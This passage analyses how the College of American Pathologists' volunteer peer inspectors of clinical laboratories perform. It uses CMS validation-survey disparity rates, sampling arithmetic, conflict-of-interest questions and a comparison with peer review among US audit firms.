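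The difference matters most for serious faults, because they are uncommon. If 6.3 percent of laboratories have a condition-level deficiency, as in the state data for 2004, someone who inspects one laboratory a year will visit one with such a deficiency about once in 16 years. Someone who inspects 30 a year will visit about two, and someone who inspects 200 will visit about a dozen. These estimates are rough, since state agencies mostly inspected physicians' offices and CAP mostly inspects hospitals. The volunteer may also be inspecting a different section from the one with the fault. Many volunteers have probably never seen a laboratory in serious trouble, and may not recognise the early signs.

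Written rules can replace some of this experience. CAP gives its volunteers detailed checklists, whereas CMS had no such list for state inspectors in 2006. Two of the state agencies that GAO interviewed had written their own so that inspectors would look at all the critical points. But some state officials warned that inspectors who rely on a checklist may not probe or observe enough. A beginner seems more likely to make that mistake than an experienced inspector. CAP told GAO that it planned to put less emphasis on documents and have inspectors question staff and watch tests. It now instructs inspectors to do both.

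There is little reason to think volunteers get much more practice today. CAP still asks a laboratory for at least one team in each two-year cycle, so a volunteer who inspects only with that team may do so just once every two years. Even a team leader, who has typically served on several inspections as a member, may have spent no more than a week or two inspecting before leading one. Full-time inspectors' caseloads may have changed since 2006, but only an enormous drop would bring them close to those of volunteers.

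CAP's main remedy for inexperience was to add professionals to the teams. In 2006 it planned to have its staff inspectors accompany more of the teams visiting laboratories that had many deficiencies at their last inspection. They would also help when a laboratory was being inspected for the first time or a team leader was leading for the first time. This would put experienced people where mistakes seemed most likely, but CAP had only 11 staff inspectors for thousands of laboratories, so most teams would still have consisted entirely of volunteers.

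None of this proves that volunteers miss more faults than full-time inspectors do. CAP made that objection in its letter and added that the new mandatory training would supplement volunteers' professional experience with guidance on how to inspect. GAO responded by repeating its figures on training and caseload, which don't measure how well inspectors perform. It did not recommend that CMS stop CAP from using volunteers or set a minimum number of inspections for each volunteer. CMS's validation surveys are a more direct test of whether the lack of practice does harm.

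## Do peer teams miss serious deficiencies?

The most direct public evidence on whether CAP's volunteers overlook serious deficiencies comes from CMS's validation surveys, in which state inspectors reinspect some of each accreditor's laboratories. In the latest usable figures, from 2019 and 2020, CAP did about as well as COLA and better than the Joint Commission, both of which employ their inspectors. But all three failed to record serious deficiencies that the state inspectors found.

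### How a validation survey works

CLIA requires CMS to inspect enough of each accreditor's laboratories to produce "a reasonable estimate" of the accreditor's performance. CMS must visit within 90 days of the accreditor's own inspection. According to CAP Today (2015), CMS inspects 80 to 120 CAP laboratories a year, with about a week's notice. It generally picks them at random but may add a laboratory after a complaint. Those laboratories are more likely to have problems, so CAP's results may look slightly worse than in a purely random sample.

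CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress* (2025) describes how the agency compares the two sets of findings. CMS counts a laboratory as a disparity if the state inspectors cite a condition-level deficiency, the accreditor's report has no comparable finding, and it is reasonable to conclude that the deficiency already existed when the accreditor visited. Each such laboratory counts once, no matter how many condition-level deficiencies the accreditor missed, and missed standard-level deficiencies do not count.

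The disparity rate for the year is then:

**Disparity rate = (laboratories where the accreditor missed at least one condition-level deficiency ÷ all laboratories that received a validation survey) × 100**

If the rate reaches 20 percent over a year, CMS must review whether the accreditor still qualifies for approval. It can also start a review at a lower rate if the surveys show widespread or systematic problems.

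The denominator of the disparity rate includes laboratories where the state inspectors found nothing serious. Suppose they visit 100 laboratories and find condition-level deficiencies in ten, and the accreditor had missed at least one such deficiency in six of those ten. The disparity rate is then 6 percent, although the accreditor missed serious deficiencies in 60 percent of the laboratories where the inspectors found them.

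### CAP's rate from 2013 to 2021

In fiscal 2013 CAP's disparity rate was 17 percent across 103 laboratories. CAP Today reported that the rate was normally under 10 percent, and Michael Datto, vice chair of the Accreditation Committee, called the new level "a bit uncomfortable". CMS still renewed CAP's approval for six years in March 2015.

With a sample of only 103, chance could have shifted the measured rate of 17 percent considerably. The standard error is the square root of 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 103, or about 3.7 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is roughly 10 to 24 percent. CAP's underlying rate could therefore have been close to its usual level, or already above the 20 percent that triggers a review.

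By fiscal 2019 the rate had fallen back to 9.7 percent, according to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2020 Report to Congress*. The same calculation gives an interval of about 4 to 15 percent, which overlaps the 2013 interval. CAP may have improved, but a drop of this size could also be due to chance.

The table compares CAP with the two other large accreditors. The 2020 figures come from the report CMS published in 2021, and the 2021 figures come from the one it published in September 2025.

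| Fiscal year | Accreditor | Validation surveys | Laboratories with condition-level deficiencies | Laboratories where the accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CAP | 124 | 13 | 12 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | COLA | 145 | 18 | 14 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | Joint Commission | 43 | 8 | 8 | 18.6% |
| 2020 | CAP | 38 | 2 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 2020 | COLA | 71 | 10 | 8 | 11.3% |
| 2020 | Joint Commission | 10 | 4 | 3 | 30.0% |
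| 2021 | CAP | 10 | 0 | 0 | Not reported |
| 2021 | COLA | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2021 | Joint Commission | 2 | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

The samples shrank because of the pandemic. CMS put validation surveys on hold in March 2020 and says the hold ended in September 2021. Across all seven accreditors, the number of surveys fell from 325 in 2019 to 123 in 2020 and 29 in 2021.

CAP's 2.6 percent rate in 2020 reflected one laboratory out of 38, which is consistent with an underlying rate from almost zero to about 14 percent. In 2021 state inspectors visited 11 CAP laboratories and cited condition-level deficiencies in one. CMS removed that survey "for administrative purposes", which left ten laboratories with no condition-level deficiencies and no rate to report.

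The Joint Commission's 30 percent is just as uncertain, since it represents three laboratories out of ten. An accreditor with an underlying rate of 10 percent would have about a one in four chance of reaching the 20 percent trigger in a sample of ten. CMS acknowledged that the figure covered only part of the year but said it would follow up on the Joint Commission's analysis of the causes and its plan to fix them.

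The last full year in the table is therefore 2019. CMS has said its next report will cover 2022 to 2024, which should show whether CAP's rate has stayed below 10 percent.

### Why the 20 percent trigger is hard to reach

An accreditor's disparity rate can't be higher than the share of its laboratories in which state inspectors find a serious deficiency. In 2019, state inspectors found serious deficiencies in 13 of CAP's 124 laboratories. Even if CAP's volunteers had missed a serious deficiency in all 13, CAP's rate would have been 10.5 percent, about half the 20 percent that triggers a review. The Joint Commission missed a serious deficiency in every laboratory where state inspectors found one, and its rate was still below 20 percent.

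The trigger is therefore a weak check on an accreditor whose laboratories are mostly sound. It also depends on how strict the state inspectors are, and GAO had found that some states were reluctant to cite condition-level deficiencies. If inspectors rarely cite serious deficiencies, their validation surveys will rarely produce a disparity, however poor the accreditor's inspection was.

CAP's volunteer teams missed at least one serious deficiency in 12 of the 13 laboratories, or 92 percent. This does not mean that they miss 92 percent of serious deficiencies, because they may have caught others in the same laboratories. The order of the visits is a bigger obstacle to estimating the share they miss.

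CAP's laboratories have 30 days to respond to their deficiencies, and the state inspectors may arrive as late as 90 days after CAP's inspection. By then a laboratory may well have corrected whatever CAP cited. For example, if 20 laboratories had one serious fault each, CAP's teams might find ten of the faults, and eight of those laboratories might fix theirs before the second visit. If the state inspectors then found all 12 remaining faults, CAP would have missed ten of the 12, or 83 percent, although its teams found half of the original 20.

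State inspectors might still cite a fault after the laboratory has fixed it, particularly if old records show it. But in the transfusion death described to GAO, the laboratory's corrections reduced the citation to standard level. The published figures don't show how often corrections lower a citation, so they can't be used to calculate the share of serious faults that CAP's volunteers catch.

The disparity rate is better for estimating how many laboratories have a serious fault that the accreditor did not record. If the 2019 sample was representative, about 600 of the 6,341 laboratories that used CAP accreditation for CLIA had such a fault, with a plausible range of about 280 to 950. This would be an underestimate if the state inspectors missed faults too.

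### Visiting later or visiting together

A later visit cannot show exactly what the first team could have seen. If nobody reviewed the control results for March, both CAP's team in April and the state inspectors in June could have found the gap. But a chemical found expired in the refrigerator in June might not have been there, or might not have expired, in April. CMS tries to allow for this by counting only deficiencies that were probably present at the first visit, which somebody has to judge afterwards.

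State inspectors could avoid the problem by coming on the same day as the accreditor. From 1999, CMS required at least one joint visit a year for each accreditor. CMS officials told GAO that joint visits let the two teams share good practice and learn about each other's programs. CMS even encouraged the teams to discuss their findings before presenting them to the laboratory.

Joint visits are a poor test of whether peer teams miss serious deficiencies, because inspectors may be more careful when somebody is watching, and if one team points out a fault, the other can add it to its own report. From 1999 to 2003, state inspectors found condition-level deficiencies that accreditors had missed in 64 of 1,371 validation reviews. Only six of the 64 were joint visits, but CMS could not say how many of the 1,371 had been joint, so GAO could not compare the rates for joint and other visits.

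Joint and separate visits can be compared for reviews of the state agencies, where federal inspectors did the checking. One of 826 joint visits (0.1 percent) revealed a condition-level deficiency that the state inspectors had missed, compared with 13 of 274 separate visits (4.7 percent). A separate visit was therefore about 39 times as likely to reveal a miss. Some of the deficiencies found on separate visits may have developed after the state inspection, but this is unlikely to explain nearly all of the difference.

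GAO concluded that separate visits were the better check and recommended fewer joint reviews of accreditors, but CMS disagreed. CAP said joint visits made up 11 percent of its validation reviews from 2002 to 2004, while the Joint Commission estimated 33 percent for its own.

CMS has since tested direct observation for hospitals and other facilities that Medicare pays. CMS's *Review of Medicare's Program for Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* for fiscal 2017 announced a pilot that would drop the second visit and have observers watch the accreditor's own inspection. CMS paused the pilot in August 2019 and resumed an improved version in fiscal 2024. Its 2025 report still describes separate visits for laboratories. Judging by GAO's figures, recorded misses would fall if CMS moved laboratories to direct observation, whether or not inspections improved.

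### Large laboratories and strict matching

CAP's officers and staff gave CAP Today several reasons for the 17 percent rate. Amy Daniels, who managed investigations for the accreditation program, said CAP might be at greater statistical risk of disparities because it accredits most of the country's large laboratories.

A team is more likely to miss a serious deficiency somewhere in a laboratory with more sections, even if it inspects each section equally carefully. Suppose a team has a 2 percent chance of missing a serious deficiency in any one section. If the sections are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 10 percent in a laboratory with five sections and 18 percent in one with ten. The disparity rate counts both laboratories equally despite this difference.

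The effect of laboratory size is less clear in the 2019 figures. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 10.5 percent of CAP's laboratories and 12.4 percent of COLA's, which are mostly in physicians' offices. If size mattered a great deal, CAP's rate should have been higher than COLA's. Large laboratories may be better managed, which would offset the greater number of things that can go wrong in them. Size also can't explain why CAP had a lower rate than the Joint Commission, since both mostly inspect hospital laboratories.

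Daniels also said that the two teams' deficiencies "really do have to match exactly". In her example, CAP cites a laboratory for not assessing an employee's competence, and the government inspectors cite it because the same employee's file has no proof of qualifications. CMS would count a disparity, and CAP's team did miss the second problem. CMS's own description of the method sounds less strict, as it requires findings to be "comparable".

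Citations of the laboratory director are a better example of a disparity that may not reflect a missed fault. When government inspectors find a deficiency, they often add a second one for the director, who is legally responsible for that area. CAP's inspectors usually cite the director only when they see a broader failure. Desiree Carlson, who chaired CAP's complaints committee, said that CMS tends to "double bill". So a CAP team could record the underlying fault and still cause a disparity because it did not cite the director.

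Carlson thought the most important change inspectors could make was to cite the director whenever a section had a problem. This would bring CAP's practice closer to that of CMS and might make directors more attentive. It would also lower CAP's disparity rate even if inspectors found no more faults, so a later fall in the rate would not necessarily mean that they had become better at finding them.

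The two systems also grade faults differently, which makes comparisons harder but does not excuse a report that leaves the fault out altogether.

### Twelve people for a day or three for a week

Daniels told CAP Today that CAP might send 12 people for one day, while the government might send three for a week. If the week has five working days, that is 12 inspector days for CAP and 15 for the government. The government team's ability to follow up over several days is probably more important than its extra time. Its inspectors can become suspicious on Monday, ask for more records, and return to the problem on Wednesday, whereas a CAP volunteer who notices something at three in the afternoon has about an hour before the team meets to prepare its findings.

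Government teams are not always that large, however. The CMS visits in the survey of public health laboratories averaged only about five inspector days.

The short visit matters most for new tests. Before using a new test on patients, a laboratory must validate it by showing that its results are accurate and repeatable. Datto pointed out that a complex genetics laboratory might have introduced six tests in two years, each with its own validation study. Federal regulators can take months or years to review a test, he said, whereas "we're trying to squeeze all that into an afternoon."

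Test validation was one of five areas that produced most of CAP's disparities. Peer inspectors should be especially good at judging it, because they validate tests themselves and know where the studies tend to be weak. But this expertise is of little use if they lack time to read the studies or do not know that a test is new. Carlson said teams were sometimes unaware that a laboratory had added a test or instrument, and CAP was considering requiring laboratories to list new instruments when they reapplied.

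### One faulty file in 300

Personnel records, another of the five areas, had been a leading source of trouble since 2008, when CMS was beginning to issue citations for them. Government inspectors check every employee's file for proof of education and experience. CAP's teams often check only a sample, because a large laboratory may have several hundred employees. "With sampling, you won't find that needle in a haystack," said Linda Palicki, who was CAP's director of continuous compliance.

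Suppose a laboratory has 300 employees, one of whom has no diploma on file, and the inspector reads 30 files chosen at random. The inspector leaves 270 files unread, so the chance of missing the faulty one is 270 ÷ 300, or 90 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding it, the inspector would have to read 270 files.

The odds improve quickly if the problem is more common:

| Faulty files out of 300 | Chance that a sample of 30 contains none of them |
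|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 30 | 4% |

Sampling can therefore explain why an inspector missed an isolated lapse, but it is unlikely to explain why they missed a widespread failure. If a tenth of the files were faulty, an inspector who read 30 would almost certainly notice.

An isolated lapse may also be harmless. Carlson mentioned an employee whose high school had burned down, so nobody could supply the diploma. But a missing document can mean that someone is running tests without the required education, and an inspector has to notice that it's missing before finding out why.

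This weakness comes mainly from how few files inspectors read, whoever the inspectors are. An accreditor's employees would also have a 90 percent chance of missing the one faulty file if they read 30 of the 300, and volunteers could read all 300 if CAP gave them the time. CAP's own staff could check diplomas before the visit, since this doesn't require a practising pathologist, and leave the volunteers free to watch people work.

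### Faults that inspectors saw but did not cite

Some disparities arise because volunteers notice a problem but do not treat it as a deficiency. Palicki said that CMS sometimes found that a laboratory had not followed a manufacturer's instructions closely enough, although CAP's inspectors had considered its approach sufficient. In 2015 a CAP working group was also looking through the disparities for cases in which a volunteer had made a recommendation but "probably should have cited a deficiency".

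This supports GAO's concern about inspectors who teach instead of citing deficiencies, since CAP probably would not have assigned the group this problem if it had never come up. But CAP Today does not say how many disparities began as recommendations, so those could be a large part of the 17 percent or only a few cases.

More time or better sampling would help inspectors who did not see a fault. Inspectors who saw it but chose to recommend a change instead of citing a deficiency need clearer rules, or a commissioner who reads their recommendations and reclassifies some as deficiencies.

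### CAP's own check on its volunteers

A CAP staff inspector who independently checks 20 requirements during a volunteer inspection sees the laboratory on the same day as the volunteers and uses the same checklist. This avoids the timing and matching problems in CMS's method.

But it is a joint visit, and the team leader knows about it in advance. Based on GAO's figures for joint visits, it will probably reveal fewer missed deficiencies than a separate inspection would. In 2006 CAP told GAO that it planned a more demanding check, in which an independent team would reinspect the same laboratory to see how consistent the findings were.

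Twenty requirements are also too few to judge one team. Suppose 1,000 requirements apply to a laboratory, and the volunteers have overlooked breaches of ten. A staff inspector who picks 20 at random has about an 82 percent chance of missing all ten. Combining the results of 200 such checks would give CAP 4,000 comparisons, enough to estimate how often volunteers and staff inspectors agree, and on which kinds of requirement they differ. Publishing the agreement rate would provide valuable evidence about volunteers, because it would compare them with staff inspectors in the same laboratories.

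### Complaints as a separate signal

Laboratory staff may know about faults that no visitor would notice. GAO describes a hospital laboratory where someone had concealed information from inspectors. It was only after a complaint that inspectors confirmed the staff had not calibrated the equipment properly, which could have affected patients.

Complaints doubled from 11 to 22 a month in late 2004, and GAO's yearly totals suggest that CAP's posters on how to complain were not the only reason.

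| Year | Complaints to CAP | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 82 | 39 |
| 2003 | 84 | 40 |
| 2004 | 170 | 70 |
| 2005, to 30 November | 290 | 74, with over 100 still under investigation |

CAP received seven complaints a month in 2003, so the number had already risen by more than half before the posters went up in October 2004. Congressional hearings that year on the Maryland hospital laboratory may have encouraged people to come forward. CAP's July 2004 policy may have too, because under it a laboratory can lose its accreditation for retaliating against a worker who complains.

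The number of complaints that CAP substantiated rose from 40 in 2003 to 70 in 2004, so many of the extra complaints were about real problems. The substantiated share fell only from 48 to 41 percent.

These figures do not show that peer inspectors missed 70 faults, because some of the problems probably began after the last inspection and some may have been too minor to count as condition-level deficiencies. Seventy complaints is also a small number for a program with more than 6,000 laboratories. Fear may have kept it low, since two CAP volunteers told GAO that a laboratory could easily work out who had complained. The figures do show that inspections every two years left many real problems for workers to report. They cannot be used to compare CAP with other accreditors, because COLA did not require a similar poster until September 2005 and the Joint Commission had no plans to require one.

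### Volunteers compared with employed inspectors

Combining 2019 and 2020 gives somewhat larger samples for comparing CAP's volunteers with the employees of COLA and the Joint Commission.

| Accreditor | Validation surveys | Share of laboratories with condition-level deficiencies | Share of those where the accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 162 | 9% | 87% | 8% |
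| COLA | 216 | 13% | 79% | 10% |
| Joint Commission | 53 | 23% | 92% | 21% |

The disparity rate is the product of the two shares before it. CAP's rate is the lowest, but its difference from COLA's could easily be due to chance. The difference from the Joint Commission's is probably not just chance, and arises mainly because state inspectors found serious deficiencies in a much larger share of the Joint Commission's laboratories. In laboratories where state inspectors found serious deficiencies, each accreditor had usually missed something.

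CAP's laboratories may have had fewer serious deficiencies at the second visit because the volunteers had already found such deficiencies and made the laboratories correct them, or because careful laboratories are more likely to choose CAP. CMS's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Government inspectors also miss serious deficiencies. Federal inspectors found deficiencies that state agencies had missed on 4.7 percent of separate visits, about the same as the accreditors' overall rate for those years (64 out of 1,371). Excluding joint visits would raise the accreditors' rate slightly, to 5.3 percent if a fifth of the reviews had been joint. The comparison is rough because state agencies mostly inspect small laboratories and different people did the checking.

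By 2019 the rate for all accreditors combined had risen to 10.5 percent. CMS had meanwhile begun to cite laboratories for gaps in personnel records, so the increase does not mean that inspectors had become twice as careless.

On this evidence, replacing volunteers with employees would not by itself greatly reduce the number of deficiencies an accreditor misses. GAO had good reasons to worry about people who inspect one laboratory a year after little training. But if their inexperience did serious harm, CAP's disparity rate should have been clearly higher than those of accreditors with full-time inspectors, and it was not in 2019 or 2020. The small samples, or the quality of the laboratories that choose CAP, could still hide a small disadvantage.

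## Can competitors and colleagues inspect each other impartially?

The disparity rate cannot show whether a particular team was too lenient with a friend or too harsh with a rival, because CMS does not separate teams that know the laboratory from teams that don't. GAO thought CAP's use of volunteers created "the appearance of a conflict of interest". It did not report any case where a conflict had changed a finding, and none of its 13 recommendations addressed the subject. It did identify several reasons why a volunteer might not be impartial, which call for different remedies.

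### Friends and rivals nearby

In 2004, people from nearby laboratories carried out 57 percent of CAP's inspections, and inspectors had to fly in for the rest. At the Maryland hospital whose laboratory prompted GAO's investigation, the inspectors who came between 1999 and 2003 worked 5 to 42 miles away. Using nearby inspectors saves money, but they are also the most likely to know the laboratory's director or compete for the same physicians' specimens.

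Friendship mostly makes an inspector more lenient. An inspector who trained with the pathologist being inspected may accept an explanation that would not satisfy a stranger, even without intending to deceive anyone.

The effect of commercial rivalry is harder to predict. An inspector might cite a competitor for every trivial gap, hoping to waste its time and embarrass its director in front of the hospital's administrator. CAP keeps findings confidential, so the inspector can't use them to win customers and has less reason to be harsh. A rival can also be too lenient, for example if the inspector hopes the laboratory will refer specialised tests to the inspector's own. Even a fair inspector may learn which instruments a competitor uses and how well it is staffed.

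CAP could learn something about these effects from its own records. If nearby teams cite fewer deficiencies than teams from farther away, and government inspectors then find more missed faults at the laboratories the nearby teams inspected, friendship is probably making inspections less thorough. GAO reported what share of teams came from nearby but did not compare their findings with those of other teams.

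### Expecting to be inspected in turn

CAP teams also inspect the volunteers' own laboratories, but how much a volunteer has to fear direct retaliation depends on how many laboratories could supply the team. Suppose 40 laboratories are similar enough and near enough to inspect a director's hospital, and CAP picks one at random each time. If the director criticises one of the 40, the chance of receiving its team at the next inspection is 1 in 40. Over five inspections, or ten years, the chance of receiving it at least once is 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12 percent. In a narrow specialty with only five qualified laboratories, it would be 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 67 percent.

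In most fields, then, a director has little reason to fear revenge from a particular colleague. A more likely problem is that directors share an interest in mild inspections. If each inspects others as leniently as they would like to be inspected, standards could slip without any agreement. Better team assignments would not prevent this, because every possible inspector has the same interest, so someone outside the exchange has to check the results.

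### When the team leader is also the boss

The team leader usually recruits from their own staff, and members who work for the leader may feel they have to comply with the leader's instructions. In GAO's hypothetical example, the leader and a team member disagree about how serious a deficiency is, and the leader tells the team to downgrade it to a recommendation. GAO based this on concerns raised by some of the volunteers it interviewed, and said only that it could happen.

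When inspectors work for their team leader, the leader's bias can affect the whole inspection. If the leader is friends with the director of the laboratory being inspected and the other inspectors defer to the leader, that friendship can influence the findings in every section, not just the ones the leader inspected. A technologist who disagrees could ask for a call to CAP's technical staff or complain to CAP afterwards, but either would mean challenging the person who sets their shifts.

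CAP's current procedures offer some protection in GAO's example, because a commissioner can turn a recommendation back into a deficiency. They offer much less if the leader persuades the team to leave the fault out.

Recruiting team members from several laboratories would help more, since fewer of them would report to the team leader. But it would also make teams harder to assemble and weaken the simple rule that each laboratory supplies one team. In 2006 CAP instead told everyone involved to take care to stay objective. GAO replied that this did not address the volunteers' concerns, and CAP said it would keep monitoring the issue.

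### CAP's rules before and after 2006

Until April 2006, CAP's policy manual prohibited team leaders from having a business, professional or personal relationship that would preclude an objective inspection, but it had no similar rule for other team members. CAP did not prohibit competing laboratories from inspecting each other, because it believed its inspectors would behave professionally. It also did not prohibit inspectors from soliciting business, such as referrals, at the end of a visit. A laboratory director would have found it awkward to refuse such a request from an inspector who had not yet submitted the report.

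CAP revised its policy that month. In its letter to GAO, CAP said it had "always had policies and procedures" against conflicts of interest and expected the stricter policy to work better.

In its 2023 manual, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) bars inspectors who have close relationships with the laboratory, forbids gifts and solicitation, and requires signed attestations. CAP still does not treat competition in itself as disqualifying.

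Letting competitors inspect each other has practical advantages. A large laboratory that receives specimens from all over the country competes with almost everyone qualified to inspect it. In a small specialty, the only people who understand a test may work for rivals. Excluding all competitors would leave CAP with more distant or less expert teams, and it would not address bias from friendships between inspectors and the people they inspect.

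CAP has been less consistent about whether laboratories should know in advance who will inspect them. In 2006 it told GAO that it planned to have its own staff assign teams centrally and to stop telling laboratories beforehand who was on them. By 2023 it was naming the team leader before the inspection and letting the laboratory object.

Telling a laboratory the inspection leader's name lets it report a quarrel or business dispute that CAP doesn't know about. But the laboratory can also ask around about the leader's reputation and look for a reason to object to a strict one. CAP could check for this by counting how often laboratories object and seeing whether those that do have worse records.

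### One organisation with several roles

Even an impartial team reports to an organisation with its own interests. CAP lobbies the federal government on behalf of pathologists, accredits the laboratories they direct and sells those laboratories proficiency testing. If it withdraws a laboratory's accreditation, it loses a paying customer and may anger a member.

The laboratory may also be able to keep operating without CAP. GAO counted 81 laboratories that lost their accreditation between 1998 and 2004. CAP had accredited 20 of them, COLA 51 and the Joint Commission 10. CMS officials said that about half of the 81 were still performing tests complex enough to require inspection. One way to continue was to move to state oversight, whose requirements can be less strict than an accreditor's.

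CAP used milder measures more often. In 2005 it had 28 laboratories on probation and required 106 to undergo an extra inspection. It made another seven stop a particular type of test and suspended a section of one. These are small shares of CAP's laboratories, but nobody knows how many deserved a sanction, so the figures do not prove that CAP was protecting its income. COLA and the Joint Commission also depend on fees from the laboratories they judge.

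CAP sells proficiency testing, which can give it a reason to be strict. CMS told GAO that CAP required this testing for substances the federal rules did not cover. The extra testing may well catch errors, but it also enlarges the market for one of CAP's main products. Laboratories can use other programs that CAP accepts, so not all of the extra business goes to CAP.

The College of American Pathologists' *Conflicts of Interest*, a policy adopted in 1981 and revised in August 2023, covers the people who run the organisation, including the Board of Governors, all committee members and the directors of CAP's political action committee. It does not mention volunteer inspectors by name. Each person covered must disclose conflicts every year and again before any decision that a conflict might affect. The chair then decides whether they may take part in the discussion and vote. They may not accept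 gifts worth more than $50 from CAP's competitors, customers or suppliers.

This policy should make it harder for a member of the Accreditation Committee to help an employer or hurt a rival. It is less useful when CAP's interests conflict with those of patients, because it tells members to decide "in the best interests of the CAP". Suppose the committee is considering revoking the accreditation of a large hospital network that pays CAP substantial fees. A member with no ties to the network has nothing to disclose, although CAP has a financial interest in the outcome.

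### Checks that CAP does not control

CMS has no stake in keeping CAP's customers happy. CAP also cannot cut off the money for CMS's oversight, because the law requires laboratories to pay fees that fund it.

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had neglected some of its duties. New reviews of CAP, COLA, the Joint Commission and Washington State's program were due between November 1997 and April 2001, but CMS finished them about 40 months late on average. Until 2005 it also focused on the accreditors' written requirements and paid little attention to how they carried out inspections, so it could easily have missed problems in how they applied a conflict of interest policy.

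CMS blamed the delays on a staff shortage. The office responsible for laboratories had shrunk from 29 full-time positions to about 21, even though the program had built up a surplus of about $70 million. Staffing limits elsewhere in the agency prevented it from using the money to hire more people.

Poor communication also weakened outside oversight in the Maryland case. State officials investigated a complaint in 2004 and found problems with the hospital's equipment for HIV and hepatitis tests, but they did not tell CAP. CAP officials said they first learned of the investigation from newspapers.

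### When accountants reviewed each other

There is little direct evidence on whether CAP's inspectors favour friends or punish rivals. The closest comparison with good data is US accounting, where audit firms used to review one another.

The accounting system began for much the same reason as CAP's. After a series of scandals in the 1970s, Congress considered regulating auditors, and the profession responded by regulating itself. Its main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, required member firms that audited listed companies to undergo a review every three years. Reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of past audit files, and published an opinion on the firm.

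Unlike a CAP laboratory, a firm could choose its reviewer, which was usually another audit firm. The association banned direct swaps, so if firm A reviewed firm B, firm B could not review firm A. The common view was still "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours", in the words of the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the reviews on the profession's behalf.

The board was vulnerable because the association funded it and withdrew the money after a dispute over its authority. CMS is independent of CAP, which gives it a considerable advantage over the board.

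In December 2001 the audit firm Deloitte & Touche gave a clean review to its competitor Arthur Andersen. Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted shredding documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB employs its own inspectors. Peer review continued, but mainly for audits of private companies.

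### Did anyone believe the reviews?

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, used 1,001 reviews of audit firms published between 1997 and 2003 to test whether companies took the reviews into account when choosing an auditor. If the reviews were just favours between friends, companies should have ignored them. The study counted the listed companies that hired or dismissed each firm in the 12 months after its review. It divided the net change by the firm's number of listed clients plus one, so that firms with no such clients could be included.

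| Reviewers' opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms that gained clients | Firms that lost clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 13% | 6% |
| Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% | 14% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% | 5% | 29% |

Firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after bad ones. Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinions and changes in clients during the year before the review, so clients were probably not just leaving firms that already had a poor reputation. Clients responded only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, which suggests that they learned something new from the reviews.

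Clean opinions were also less common among firms with past audit failures, meaning firms whose clients had faced action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, over misleading accounts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the SEC may have used the reviews to decide whom to investigate.

These results show that reviewers could tell better firms from worse ones, but not how many serious weaknesses they missed or left out. More than half the firms received some criticism, but only 4 percent received one of the two worst opinions. Hilary and Lennox acknowledge that some reviewers may have failed to detect serious problems.

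### Competitors gave worse opinions

Hilary and Lennox also compared reviewers who competed with the firm under review to those who did not. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were within 50 miles of each other. In a sample of 880 reviews, competitors gave significantly less favourable opinions, after allowing for the size of both firms and several other characteristics. The difference was smaller but still significant when the limit was 150 miles.

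The study doesn't show which reviewers were right. Hilary and Lennox suspect that reviewers with no competitive interest were too lenient, but the competitors may have been too harsh. Competitors may also have noticed more because they knew the local market better. Firms could respond publicly to reviews they thought were unfair, and Hilary and Lennox found no case of a firm disagreeing. This makes it less likely that competitors were inventing faults, though firms may have thought that arguing would only draw attention to the criticism.

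This finding gives CAP a reason to check its own data before banning competitors as inspectors. If rivals are the stricter inspectors, a ban could make inspections more lenient. The finding also casts some doubt on the idea that neighbours will generally protect each other, since the study defined most competitors by distance.

Firms that reviewed others received better opinions themselves. Reviewers may have been kinder to fellow reviewers, perhaps for fear of being inspected in turn, or better firms may have been more likely to get reviewing work. The same comparison would be of little use at CAP, where almost every laboratory has to supply inspectors.

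### Choosing a more agreeable reviewer

In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) extended the data to 1,982 reviews published through 2007 and found clearer signs of manipulation. For 907 pairs of consecutive reviews, they checked whether the firm had changed its reviewer. Firms changed reviewers after 18 of the 26 reviews that gave one of the two worst opinions (69 percent), compared with 283 of the 881 that gave a better one (32 percent).

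A firm might have an innocent reason to replace a reviewer, such as wanting a second opinion. Lennox and Pittman therefore estimated what would have happened if firms had made the opposite choice. They found some evidence that the opinions would have been worse, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level and is far from conclusive.

CAP laboratories have less opportunity to do this, because CAP assigns the team. The accounting association also appointed teams for a few firms, and these teams were more likely to give unfavourable opinions. Hilary and Lennox's sample included only 14 such reviews, and the firms that asked for them may have been unusual. Even so, the two studies suggest that stopping organisations from choosing their own inspectors matters more than stopping competitors from inspecting each other. CAP laboratories still have a little of that choice through their right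 to object.

### Were independent inspectors better?

The new federal inspectors had no firm of their own to protect and did not depend on the audit firms for work. Yet Lennox and Pittman examined 545 of their reports and found that, after accounting for other differences between firms, companies were about as likely to stay with a criticised auditor as with one that received a clean report.

Companies may have ignored the federal reports because of what the inspectors had to leave out, so their reaction doesn't show that the federal inspections were worse. The law keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, and the reports give no overall grade. Lennox and Pittman found that clients had responded mainly to these two things in the peer reviews.

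Other researchers disagree about which system was better at judging audits. Lennox and Pittman describe a 2007 study by Gunny and Zhang, which judged audits by the quality of clients' reported earnings. Earnings were less reliable where federal inspectors had found breaches of accounting rules, but earnings quality was not significantly related to peer review results. Casterella and colleagues (2009) viewed peer review more favourably. Using an insurer's confidential records, they found that firms with bad reviews tended to overwork their staff and accept risky clients.

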